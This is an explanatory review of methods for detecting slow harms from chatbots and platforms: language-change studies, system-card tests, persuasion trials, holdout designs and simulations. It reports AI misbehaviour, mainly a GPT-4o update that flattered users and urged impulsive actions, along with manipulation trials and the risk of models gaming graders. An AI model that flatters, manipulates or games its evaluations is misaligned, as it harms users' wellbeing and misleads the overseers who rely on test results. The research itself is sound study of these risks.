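Another comparison is possible because chatbots answer some questions better than others. If people are asking one another for help less because of chatbots, the decline should appear first in communities that handle questions a chatbot can answer. Researchers have reported such declines, including one of 25% at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts in Reddit communities of this kind rose by 5.1% relative to a comparison group after ChatGPT's launch. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decline of 3.4% to a rise of about 14.5%.

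This is evidence against a large effect, because the interval excludes most of the declines found in earlier studies, including one of 8.3% in Reddit advice communities. Stack Overflow's decline could still be real, since people may have left one site and stayed on another. Post counts also don't distinguish posts written by people from those written by chatbots, or measure whether the answers are as good as before. Still, the result suggests that forums don't necessarily lose their volunteers to AI assistants.

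### Counting the words that AI favours

Researchers have found the clearest signs of AI across a whole population in language. One method comes from the study of epidemics. To estimate how many people Covid-19 killed, statisticians compared total deaths with the number expected from earlier years, without needing to know why each person died. The extra deaths are called excess mortality. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) applied the same idea to words that language models overuse, such as "delves".

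Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the method and applied it to nearly 1.2 million papers. For each of 379 words, they fitted a straight line to its use from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. By December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a predicted 33%.

The difference of 17 percentage points is the least that AI could have contributed, but it leaves out AI-edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. To allow for them, the team used this formula:

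share with AI help ≥ (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

For "these" the result is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25%. Without AI, 67 of every 100 abstracts would have lacked the word, and 17 of those 67 now contain it. To produce that increase, AI would have had to be used on at least a quarter of abstracts, even if it always added "these".

Tracking a single word still misses many papers written with AI help, so the team counted papers containing at least one word from a larger set and chose the set that gave the highest reliable minimum for the share. By this measure, 89% of papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI help somewhere in the main text. In passages of equal length, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points. For 2024, it gives a share of 52% for full papers,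 while studies that used only the simple difference gave 12% to 16%. A monitor relying on the older method would have greatly underestimated how fast AI was spreading.

The estimate depends on the straight line, which becomes less reliable every year. Researchers may start using words common in AI text when they write without its help, or avoid those words so that they don't appear to have used AI. Holzwarth and colleagues think these changes are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, and their figures roughly agree with surveys in which scientists report their own use.

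The count also can't show whether the change is good or bad. In 2025, the estimated share was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries. The marked words used to be much rarer in papers from those other countries, but by 2025 they were about equally common in both groups. This convergence could be a loss of variety, or it could mean that scientists who aren't native speakers no longer struggle to write in English. To tell whether AI is harming science, researchers would have to measure something else, such as invented references or the range of ideas. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that invented references have become more common.

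Estimates of AI writing on the wider web depend heavily on the choice of pages. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages with software that detects AI writing. The Next Web (2026) reports that about 10% of all pages in a random sample from July 2026 showed signs of AI, but that the figure was over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's launch. The lower figure is a poor measure of what people publish now because it includes many pages too old to have been written by a chatbot.

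### Do people talk more like chatbots?

Written text can't show whether people's own language has changed, because they may have pasted in a chatbot's words. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study that found writing styles in journals, local news and social media became much less varied after ChatGPT's release. Pasted text could produce that result even if everyone still spoke as before.

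*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examined 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Between 2019–2021 and 2023–2025, the use of 20 words that AI uses especially often rose by an average of about 23%, while the use of their synonyms hardly changed. Fourteen of the 20 words became more common and six became less common. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but this change was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues did not determine whether AI caused the overall rise or the words were already becoming popular.

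Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues came closer to an answer in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended to podcasts from April 2026. They used synthetic control with words in place of countries. For "delve", they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a mix whose frequency had followed the same path as that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. They applied the method to 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classed as spontaneous conversation.

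In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common relative to their controls. When the researchers reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in earlier years, the rise disappeared, so it is unlikely to be part of an older trend.

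To test whether talking to a chatbot can cause such a change, the team had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot used a randomly chosen word from each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed anything about its choice of words. The experiment shows that the chatbot's wording influenced people's own, though only over a few minutes.

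Together these results make a convincing case that chatbots have influenced how some people speak, but the change may be harmless. People also pick up words from one another, and Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that ChatGPT users adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to other people. Unusually, though, millions of people talk to the same few chatbots, so small adjustments can all go in the same direction. Whether this matters depends on whether opinions and ways of reasoning spread as words do, which Yakura and colleagues raise as a question for later research.

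Some of the change has also reversed. "Delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its synthetic control, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a sample covering all subjects. By then people had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have remained common. A team studying only "delve" would have reported a lasting change if it had stopped in early 2024, and might have missed the change if it had started in 2025.

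Exposure to AI doesn't always make people sound alike, either. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that people coached by an AI in supportive conversation often borrowed short phrases such as "it sounds like", but their messages remained much more varied than those of AI models. There is less evidence for claims about wider behaviour. *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a paper on people who deal with customer-service chatbots, but that paper proposes a theory that nobody has yet tested. It provides no evidence that customers or staff have come to write or act more like chatbots.

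### When nobody is left to compare

All these methods need something to compare against that the system has not yet affected. In the Facebook study, this soon ran out. Once every college had Facebook, new adopters could only be compared with earlier ones, which can hide a growing harm. Suppose Facebook makes students two points lonelier in the first year and four points lonelier by the second. If college A gets it a year before college B, then in the year that B joins, loneliness rises by two points at both colleges. Difference-in-differences then gives an effect of zero, although Facebook has harmed students at both. With methods that avoid this error, Braghieri and colleagues could follow the effect for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived.

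Chatbots give researchers even fewer groups to compare. OpenAI released ChatGPT in most of the world on the same day, and it had more than 100 million users within two months. According to Pew surveys that Digital Applied (2026) reproduces, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 23% in 2023 to 49% in early 2026. Adults who don't use chatbots are a poor comparison group, because most chose not to and they still live among people who do.

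Yakura and colleagues got round this problem by comparing words instead of people, since ChatGPT clearly favours some words over others. Researchers studying loneliness or political hostility have no similar comparison to use. Even for words, the opportunity lasted only about 18 months, while most people used the same model. People now use many models, which favour different words.

Researchers can still study new features, later bans and places where a system arrives late. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that some questions about social media no longer have an observable answer, just as nobody will ever know what America would be like if it had not come to depend on cars. If a system would otherwise launch everywhere at once, researchers will have a sound comparison group only if someone arranges for part of the population to get it later.

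## What can be tested with people before full release?

Before fully releasing a system, a company's staff can try to imagine slow harms, test the model for traits that might cause them, pay people to try the system, or delay the launch for some users to create a comparison group. Each method comes closer to ordinary use than the one before, but the later ones cost more and expose more people to any harm the system does.

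### Imagining harms in advance

The cheapest approach can be used before a working system exists. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to generate examples of possible harms from a short description of a planned product. A language model first lists the people the product might affect. For software that screens job applicants, these include the applicant, the hiring manager, the applicant's family and future applicants. Each of them gets a row in a table, and the columns list ways the software might go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified person. For each cell, the method produces a short unfinished story in which readers imagine themselves in that person's place. Paid participants and a language model then complete the story with a harm.

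The team applied the method to five products and examined 4,113 possible harms suggested by GPT-3 and 98 people. The model and the people produced similar numbers of unique harms but of different types, so together they gave more variety than either alone. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would have missed. They also pointed out that the method replaces thinking up harms with reviewing them. Each product had more than 800 harms to review on average, with no indication of which were likely.

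All five products made yes-or-no decisions, and the columns described kinds of error. An assistant could make people lonelier or their opinions more alike without making any errors. A team worried about this could add a column for a system that works as intended and that millions of people use daily for two years. The answers would still be guesses, but they could help the team decide what to measure later.

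### Testing the model for warning signs

AI companies publish many of their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Recent cards cover several traits that might cause slow harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a sycophancy test in which a model answers a fixed set of realistic messages, and each answer is scored for how sycophantic it is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. A grading model checks whether replies in difficult conversations comply with company policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a later version in which another AI plays the user and reacts to each reply, so that problems can develop over a long conversation.

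| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5's main model: 0.052 |
| Acceptable replies on emotional reliance | GPT-5 in August 2025: 50.7% | GPT-5 in October 2025: 97.6% |
| The same, with an AI playing the user | GPT-5.5 Instant: 98.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 96.1%* |

*OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the test with simulated users. OpenAI built the emotional reliance tests around conversations that its models had handled badly, so none of these percentages are rates for ordinary use. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that such tests measure only whether a model violated the company's policy. Hundreds of replies that each comply with the policy can still gradually replace a friend's advice.

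Companies also test for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts slanted opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals as bias. According to MediaPost, the worst-case scores of two older models were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of its models' responses to real users showed signs of political bias.

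Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models on whether they treated opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Claude graded the answers, and Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade those for 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was neutral in tone but didn't do what the user asked. A model's score therefore depends partly on how the grader assesses fairness.

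These tests assess one answer, or one pair of answers, at a time, so public debate could still narrow even if a model got a perfect score. To check for this, a company would also have to compare its model's answers with those of rival models.

### Do the scores predict what happens in use?

A useful score would predict how a model behaves with real users, and that behaviour would predict harm. OpenAI has published some evidence on whether scores predict behaviour. Its sycophancy score fell by 64% between GPT-4o and GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users, so the score from fixed messages predicted the improvement fairly well. But this is only one comparison, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to lower its sycophancy scores, which may teach a model to avoid whatever the grader recognises without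 making it less flattering in other ways.

A year later, in tests where an AI played the user, the share of replies that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. OpenAI saw no such increase in tests with real users and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users may have behaved unlike real ones, or the live test may have been too small to detect a change in such rare conversations.

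These comparisons measure what the model writes, and it is harder to establish whether that writing harms people. The best evidence comes from trials such as the one by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in which three weeks with a flattering version of GPT-4o left people less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral version did. But the researchers deliberately made those versions different, so the trial can't show how much harm OpenAI prevents by lowering a model's sycophancy score from 0.145 to 0.052.

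### Trials with recruited users

Google tests some of its models on paid participants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial in which 610 people in Britain either read flashcards about an issue or discussed it with a chatbot. The team instructed the chatbot to persuade them and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro used these techniques more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the team found no significant difference in how many people changed their views or behaviour.

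That null result is weak evidence that the two models are equally persuasive. Only 421 participants talked to a chatbot. If half of them used each model, the comparison could reliably detect only a large gap, such as 30% of people changing their minds with one model and 43% with the other.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read one-sided information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and instructed it either to use manipulative techniques or not to deceive anyone. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their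 bonus. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. Both versions changed more people's opinions than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On supplements, the second version was worse than the cards at strengthening the views people already held. Counting manipulative cues alone would therefore have been a poor way for a company to judge which version changed more minds. Akbulut and colleagues still consider the count important because they think manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails.

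The results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed statistically significant differences. A company that tests a model only on Americans may learn little about its effects on Indian users.

A model's willingness to persuade is separate from its success at persuading. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions, including some related to radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. This is consistent with Google's finding that the model fell below its threshold for dangerous manipulation, because that threshold concerns how far a model can change people's beliefs and behaviour.

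Each participant in Google's trials had only one conversation, so the trials could not show effects that build up over time. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't ethically justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they look for small changes as a sign of larger risks.

Longer trials are possible, as the three- to eight-week studies show, but they are hard to fit between releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. By the time a team had recruited people, run a four-week trial and analysed the data, the next update would be nearly ready.

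### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

Companies can learn more about ordinary use by releasing a system in stages, starting with a small group. What they learn depends on who is in that group. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced a limited preview for trusted partners at the US government's request. Such partners may find security flaws, but their experience is weak evidence of how months of use would affect the public.

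OpenAI tested ordinary ChatGPT updates differently. It ran automated tests, had experts try the model and checked for safety problems. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, a randomised trial of two versions of a product. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 passed this process but turned out to be badly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

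The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to weigh the favourable results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to release the update.

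The roll-out began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the people in it liked the update. Their ratings accurately measured approval, but approval was a poor guide to whether the model was good for them. Claude's users similarly gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. The problem was easy to spot after launch because the change was sudden. If OpenAI had introduced the same behaviour in ten small steps, each might have done slightly better than the last in an A/B test, and no single step would have alarmed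 anyone.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and the test of GPT-5 came three months later. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an extra "alpha" phase for some updates, with users who volunteer to give feedback.

### When an early measure stands in for a later one

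OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. But any test that ends before release has to rely on early results of some kind. Early results that researchers use to predict later ones are called surrogate outcomes. Cancer researchers, for instance, may use tumour size to predict whether a patient will die.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early results into one prediction. The method needs a trial with early results and a separate set of older records with both early and later results. From the records, researchers estimate the average later outcome *Y* for people with any given early results *s*. This is the surrogate index:

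*h*(*s*) = average *Y* among people whose early results are *s*

They then calculate the index for everyone in the trial:

predicted long-term effect = average *h* with the new version − average *h* with the old version

The prediction is right on average if three conditions hold. First, the trial must make a fair comparison, which random assignment provides. Second, early results must have the same relationship to later ones in the trial as in the records. Third, the early results must capture the version's whole effect on later outcomes, so that people with the same early results have the same later outcomes on average, whichever version they used.

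These conditions can be reasonable. Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job training programme in California and found that employment in the first 18 months could have predicted the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The prediction was more precise than the direct measurement, with a 35% smaller standard error, because it left out much of the chance variation in people's later careers. But this was a favourable case, because early employment is closely related to later employment. A user's opinion of a chatbot is a much weaker predictor of whether they will have friends a year later.

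Suppose a company wants to know how an update will affect loneliness after a year, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its old records show that users who were more satisfied in their first week were less lonely a year later:

*h* = 8 − (0.5 × satisfaction)

The invented figures below show what happens if the update pleases users but also leads them to see their friends less often.

| | Old version | New version | Difference |
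|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in the first week (0–10) | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Predicted loneliness after a year | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Meetings with friends per week | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Actual loneliness after a year | 5.0 | 5.3 | +0.3 |

The company predicts that users will become 0.5 points less lonely, but they become 0.3 points lonelier. The 0.8-point error is the part of the effect that does not occur through satisfaction. Testing more users would not reduce this error, but it would make the company more confident in its wrong prediction.

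The company could have avoided the mistake by also recording how often people met their friends. If each weekly meeting lowers loneliness by 0.8 points, the index becomes:

*h* = 12 − (0.5 × satisfaction) − (0.8 × meetings)

This gives the correct values, 5.0 for the old version and 5.3 for the new one. But someone has to suspect before the trial that friendships might matter, and lists of imagined harms can help with that.

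The index can still be wrong if the old records are misleading. Sociable people may be less lonely for reasons other than how often they meet their friends, in which case 0.8 is too high. The old link between satisfaction ratings and loneliness may also no longer hold if people used to be satisfied because the assistant solved their problems and are now satisfied because it flatters them.

Athey and colleagues suggest using additional outcomes to check the assumptions. For example, the company could use first-week data to predict loneliness at six months, then survey users at six months before it trusts a prediction of loneliness at two years. It would need some users who are still on the old version to do this.

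### Keeping some users on the old version

A normal staged release ends too soon to detect slow harms. Suppose a company gives an update to a random 1% of users in the first week, 10% by the third, 50% by the sixth and everyone by the tenth. The company can compare users who have the update with users who don't for less than ten weeks. A holdout group, like the one Twitter kept for at least four years, extends the comparison.

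The right length depends partly on the size of the harm. If a harm grows by 0.01 SD a month, the sample-size formula for trials of individuals gives these figures:

| Time since release | Difference between groups | Survey answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| 6 months | 0.06 SD | 4,400 |
| 12 months | 0.12 SD | 1,100 |

A company with 500 million users has five million people in a 1% holdout, so it could detect this harm within three months if it ran the survey. But if the harm didn't begin until the ninth month, the company couldn't detect it any sooner, however many users it had. Large companies should therefore choose the length of a holdout based on how long the suspected harm would take to appear. A few months might be enough for loneliness, while an effect on how children learn to form opinions could take years.

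Frequent updates make long holdouts hard to interpret. At the pace of GPT-4o's updates, a group that stayed on one version for a year would miss about five of them, and the comparison would measure only their combined effect. The company could instead withhold a single feature, such as the assistant's memory of past conversations, and give the group everything else. The result would be easier to interpret, and the people in the group would give up less.

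Users in the holdout group can also undermine the comparison by getting the feature elsewhere. Suppose 90% of ordinary users use the memory feature, and 30% of the holdout group use a similar one in a rival's app. The measured difference is then 60% of the feature's effect on a person who uses it. An effect of 0.10 SD would look like 0.06 SD, and the company would need about 4,400 answers per group instead of 1,600 to detect it.

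People in the holdout still talk to friends who have the feature. Because of this spillover, a holdout of scattered individuals measures only the local effect of having the feature oneself, however long the holdout lasts. The company could get closer to the global effect of everyone having it by delaying the feature in whole towns or schools.

### Ethical objections

People in a holdout group may not know they are in one. Asking for consent would solve this but leave only volunteers, who may not be typical users. A committee chaired by independent academics reviewed the trials run by Akbulut and colleagues, and companies could submit long holdouts to the same kind of review.

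A holdout can also deny people a benefit. OpenAI's October 2025 update for people in distress raised the share of acceptable replies on one difficult self-harm test from 87.4% to 93.3%. A 1% holdout would have kept about eight million weekly users on the older model. At the rate OpenAI reported that month, about 12,000 of them would have had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Few people would accept leaving them on the older model to get a better estimate. Safety improvements should go to everyone, and holdouts make more sense for features of uncertain value, such as a warmer personality.

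The opposite objection is that a company with good reason to suspect harm should not expose 99% of its users while it collects data on the other 1%. Such a company can instead give the feature to a few people and withhold it from most until the results are in. It also helps to decide in advance which results would stop the release. Otherwise, staff who find signs of harm in the eighth month will have to argue against a feature that users already like. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position in April 2025, when their concerns conflicted with good ratings.

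## Can simulated societies predict harm?

A computer simulation exposes no real users to harm, so it avoids the ethical problems of holdout groups. It can cover years in a few hours. It can also simulate the same society with and without an AI system, which would directly show the system's effect on the whole society if simulated people behaved like real ones.

### From simple rules to language models

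An agent-based model is a program that simulates people, called agents, each with traits and rules of behaviour. The agents interact over many rounds, and the program records what happens to the group. In a classic design called bounded confidence, each agent has an opinion and in every round adopts the average of all opinions within a certain distance of its own. Suppose six agents start at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the distance is four points, all six agree on 5 after three rounds. If it is three points, they split into two groups at about 2.6 and 7.4 and stay there.

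The program contains no instruction to form camps, so such models can show how a threshold might produce a social harm. But the outcome depends on a number the modeller chose. The agents also exchange numbers instead of arguments, so the model can't represent the difference between a polite post and an insult.

Researchers can now replace the rule with a language model. The program describes a person to the model, shows it a feed and asks what that person would do. The agents can then write posts and react to wording, but it's harder to tell why they act as they do.

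### A platform of 500 AI users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used this method to build a small social network run by GPT-4o-mini. A simulation works as follows:

1. Each of 500 agents gets a persona from a respondent to a large US election survey, including age, income, religion and party. The language model adds details such as a job and hobbies.
2. The program picks an agent at random. Its feed has ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five from strangers, with popular posts more likely to appear.
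3. The model decides whether the agent reposts something or writes a post about one of ten news headlines. The agent can also follow another user.
4. Reposts make a post more visible to strangers, and new follows change what the agent sees later.
5. After 10,000 steps, the researchers measure who follows whom and whose posts spread.

They measured political separation with the E–I index, which compares links between parties (external) with links inside them (internal):

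E–I index = (external − internal) ÷ (external + internal)

The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92% of links were between users in the same party. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11 on average and almost zero in one run.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, in more extreme forms than a real company would probably accept.

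| Remedy | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts first | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203 | Partisan users gained more of an advantage, and parties stayed separate |
| Favour less popular posts | The most-followed user had 132 followers | No measurable change in separation or the partisan advantage |
| Show more posts from the other party | Very little | Agents still engaged mainly with their own side |
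| Promote empathy and reasoning | Links between parties rose from about 8% to 13%, and the partisan advantage shrank | Attention became slightly more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Very little | Agents followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | Very little | Attention became slightly more concentrated |

The paper suggests that the problem lies in how these networks grow. Emotional reposts make some users visible, those users gain followers, and the new links determine what people see next. A similar process probably explains why turning off the algorithm in the X trial did not undo its effect. But the paper overstates its findings when it says that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms, because the basic platform favoured popular posts from strangers, and removing that preference made attention much less unequal. The claim is better supported for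 political separation, which remained under the newest-first feed.

That separation could also come from the language model. *General Social Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Leskovec and others whose title says that language models "overestimate political homophily", the tendency to form links with people of similar politics. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other models, but all three may exaggerate homophily in the same way. The simulation measured links between users rather than hostility, so it can't show whether a remedy would make people less hostile.

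Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that language models are black boxes with their own biases, and that simulations built on them are hard to check against real data. They also did not test whether people would want to use the improved platforms. Each run took several hours, which limited how many settings they could try. They present their findings as a starting point for further research.

### Testing a policy or a chatbot on simulated people

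In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose that platforms test policies on simulated users before trying them on real ones. To make the simulated users more realistic, they trained a small language model on Twitter data, first to imitate what users did and then to favor users' real actions over alternatives the model had generated. The model chose the same type of action as the real user 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% before this training and 36.1% for random choices.

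Huang and colleagues gave the agents news about abortion from 2022, beginning with the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. The agents' opinions moved further apart, especially with a recommendation system. The researchers consider the simulation realistic because average opinion changed as they expected. A comparison with opinion polls would have been a stronger test.

PolicySim can also search for better policies. It tries different recommendations and learns from a reward given when agents with opposing views interact without abuse. This raised the share of interactions between opposing sides from 4% to 56% and reduced toxicity. In a separate test, limiting the reach of some users cut the spread of a false claim from 40% to 24%.

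But the policy that brought opponents together also moved average opinion from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to +1, towards support for anti-abortion laws. A company that checked only its targets would miss this. Such a search may also find policies that work only because of quirks in the agents that real people don't share. The high accuracy on individual actions doesn't rule this out, because the accuracy test didn't measure how users respond to a new policy.

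A simulated classroom shows how much a simulation's results can depend on its rules. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulates 20 students, each with scores from 0 to 1 for stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. Fixed rules determine how the students chat and quarrel. A stressed student can confide in a friend, keep the worry private or consult a chatbot. The chatbot follows one of six prompts, which instruct it, for example, to affirm everything or to propose solutions. A second language model call is then used to determine how much the exchange should change the student's scores.

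The researchers ran the simulation for 50 days in ten classrooms. In all ten, students with an affirming chatbot or one that stirred up anger ended up less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than students without one. The chatbot that proposed solutions made no consistent difference. The affirming chatbot also seemed to reduce stress slightly, but this effect reversed when the researchers scaled down the changes chosen by the language model.

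The finding on self-reliance was more stable, but the simulation's rules partly guarantee it. Without AI, a student's self-reliance cannot fall, and it rises by 0.02 to 0.06 whenever the student confides in a friend, makes up after a quarrel or keeps a worry private. Even if a chatbot had no effect on self-reliance, a student who consulted it ten times would miss a gain of at least 0.2 (unless self-reliance had already reached its maximum), and the simulation would record this as harm. Tamai and Dan disclose this rule and state that their figures "do not measure effects on human users".

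### Realistic conversations and unrealistic people

Simulated conversations can look convincing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people compared real Reddit discussions with AI-written ones. They identified the real one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the simulated discussion and 56% when Meta's Llama 3 did. The people who did best said they had noticed the AI's formal tone, politeness, tendency to agree and avoidance of controversy.

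Developers train chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive, which may make them poor stand-ins for angry people. *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization* (Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues, 2026) simulated chats between Democrats and Republicans to study political hostility. Warmth towards the other party rose by about six degrees among simulated Democrats and one degree among simulated Republicans, whether they discussed immigration or the meaning of life. The research on humans cited in the paper suggests that neutral topics reduce hostility more.

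Agents don't always drift towards agreement, though. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a reasoning task on which AI groups converged earlier than human groups, but also a political simulation in which opinions polarised. Researchers therefore can't correct these simulations simply by adding disagreement.

Simulated people also vary too little. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that models favour words that were common in their training data, so simulated answers can converge on the most frequent options. Detailed personas don't fully solve this. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that models still underrepresent some social groups, and *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* describes similar concerns about variety. A simulation in which everyone resembles a typical user could easily miss harm to a small group, such as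 people who rely heavily on a chatbot for emotional support.

Researchers can also simulate the platform but measure its effects on real people. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025), 122 people spent ten minutes on a network with 30 AI users who had already discussed universal basic income. Participants who saw a hostile debate perceived more emotion, stronger group identities and less uncertainty in what others wrote than those who saw a moderate one. This measures real reactions without exposing people to a hostile feed for months, but ten minutes is too short to reveal a slow harm.

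### Can simulated people predict a change?

A simulation that reproduces people's current behaviour may still fail to predict how a new system would change it. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two trials that had encouraged Covid-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for the comparison. Four language models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

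The team then trained the models on a pilot sample of a fifth of the participants in each trial. The predicted vaccination rates became much more accurate, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced the pilot's chance errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment seemed to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and models trained on the pilot alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Overall, their errors were no easier to distinguish from chance than those of a forecast of no effect from any intervention. Some of the untrained models also predicted that richer and better-educated people would be much more likely to get vaccinated, which was largely untrue in these trials.

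Results are better for survey experiments, in which people read something and answer questions immediately. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans in 70 such experiments with 469 effects. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies published after its training ended, but were systematically too large. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. Correlations were lower for 15 very large studies that compared many interventions.

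Models are also worse at predicting who will respond differently than at predicting overall effects. *The AI interviewer* cites a comparison with 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor. A researcher would have to predict an interaction to foresee that a feed will affect new users but not people who have used it for years.

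Predictions can also fail under new conditions. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that models trained to predict behaviour from descriptions of experiments could even reverse a true relationship when the conditions changed, and that standard tests missed this failure. A platform faces the same risk when it tries to predict the effect of a ranking system nobody has used before.

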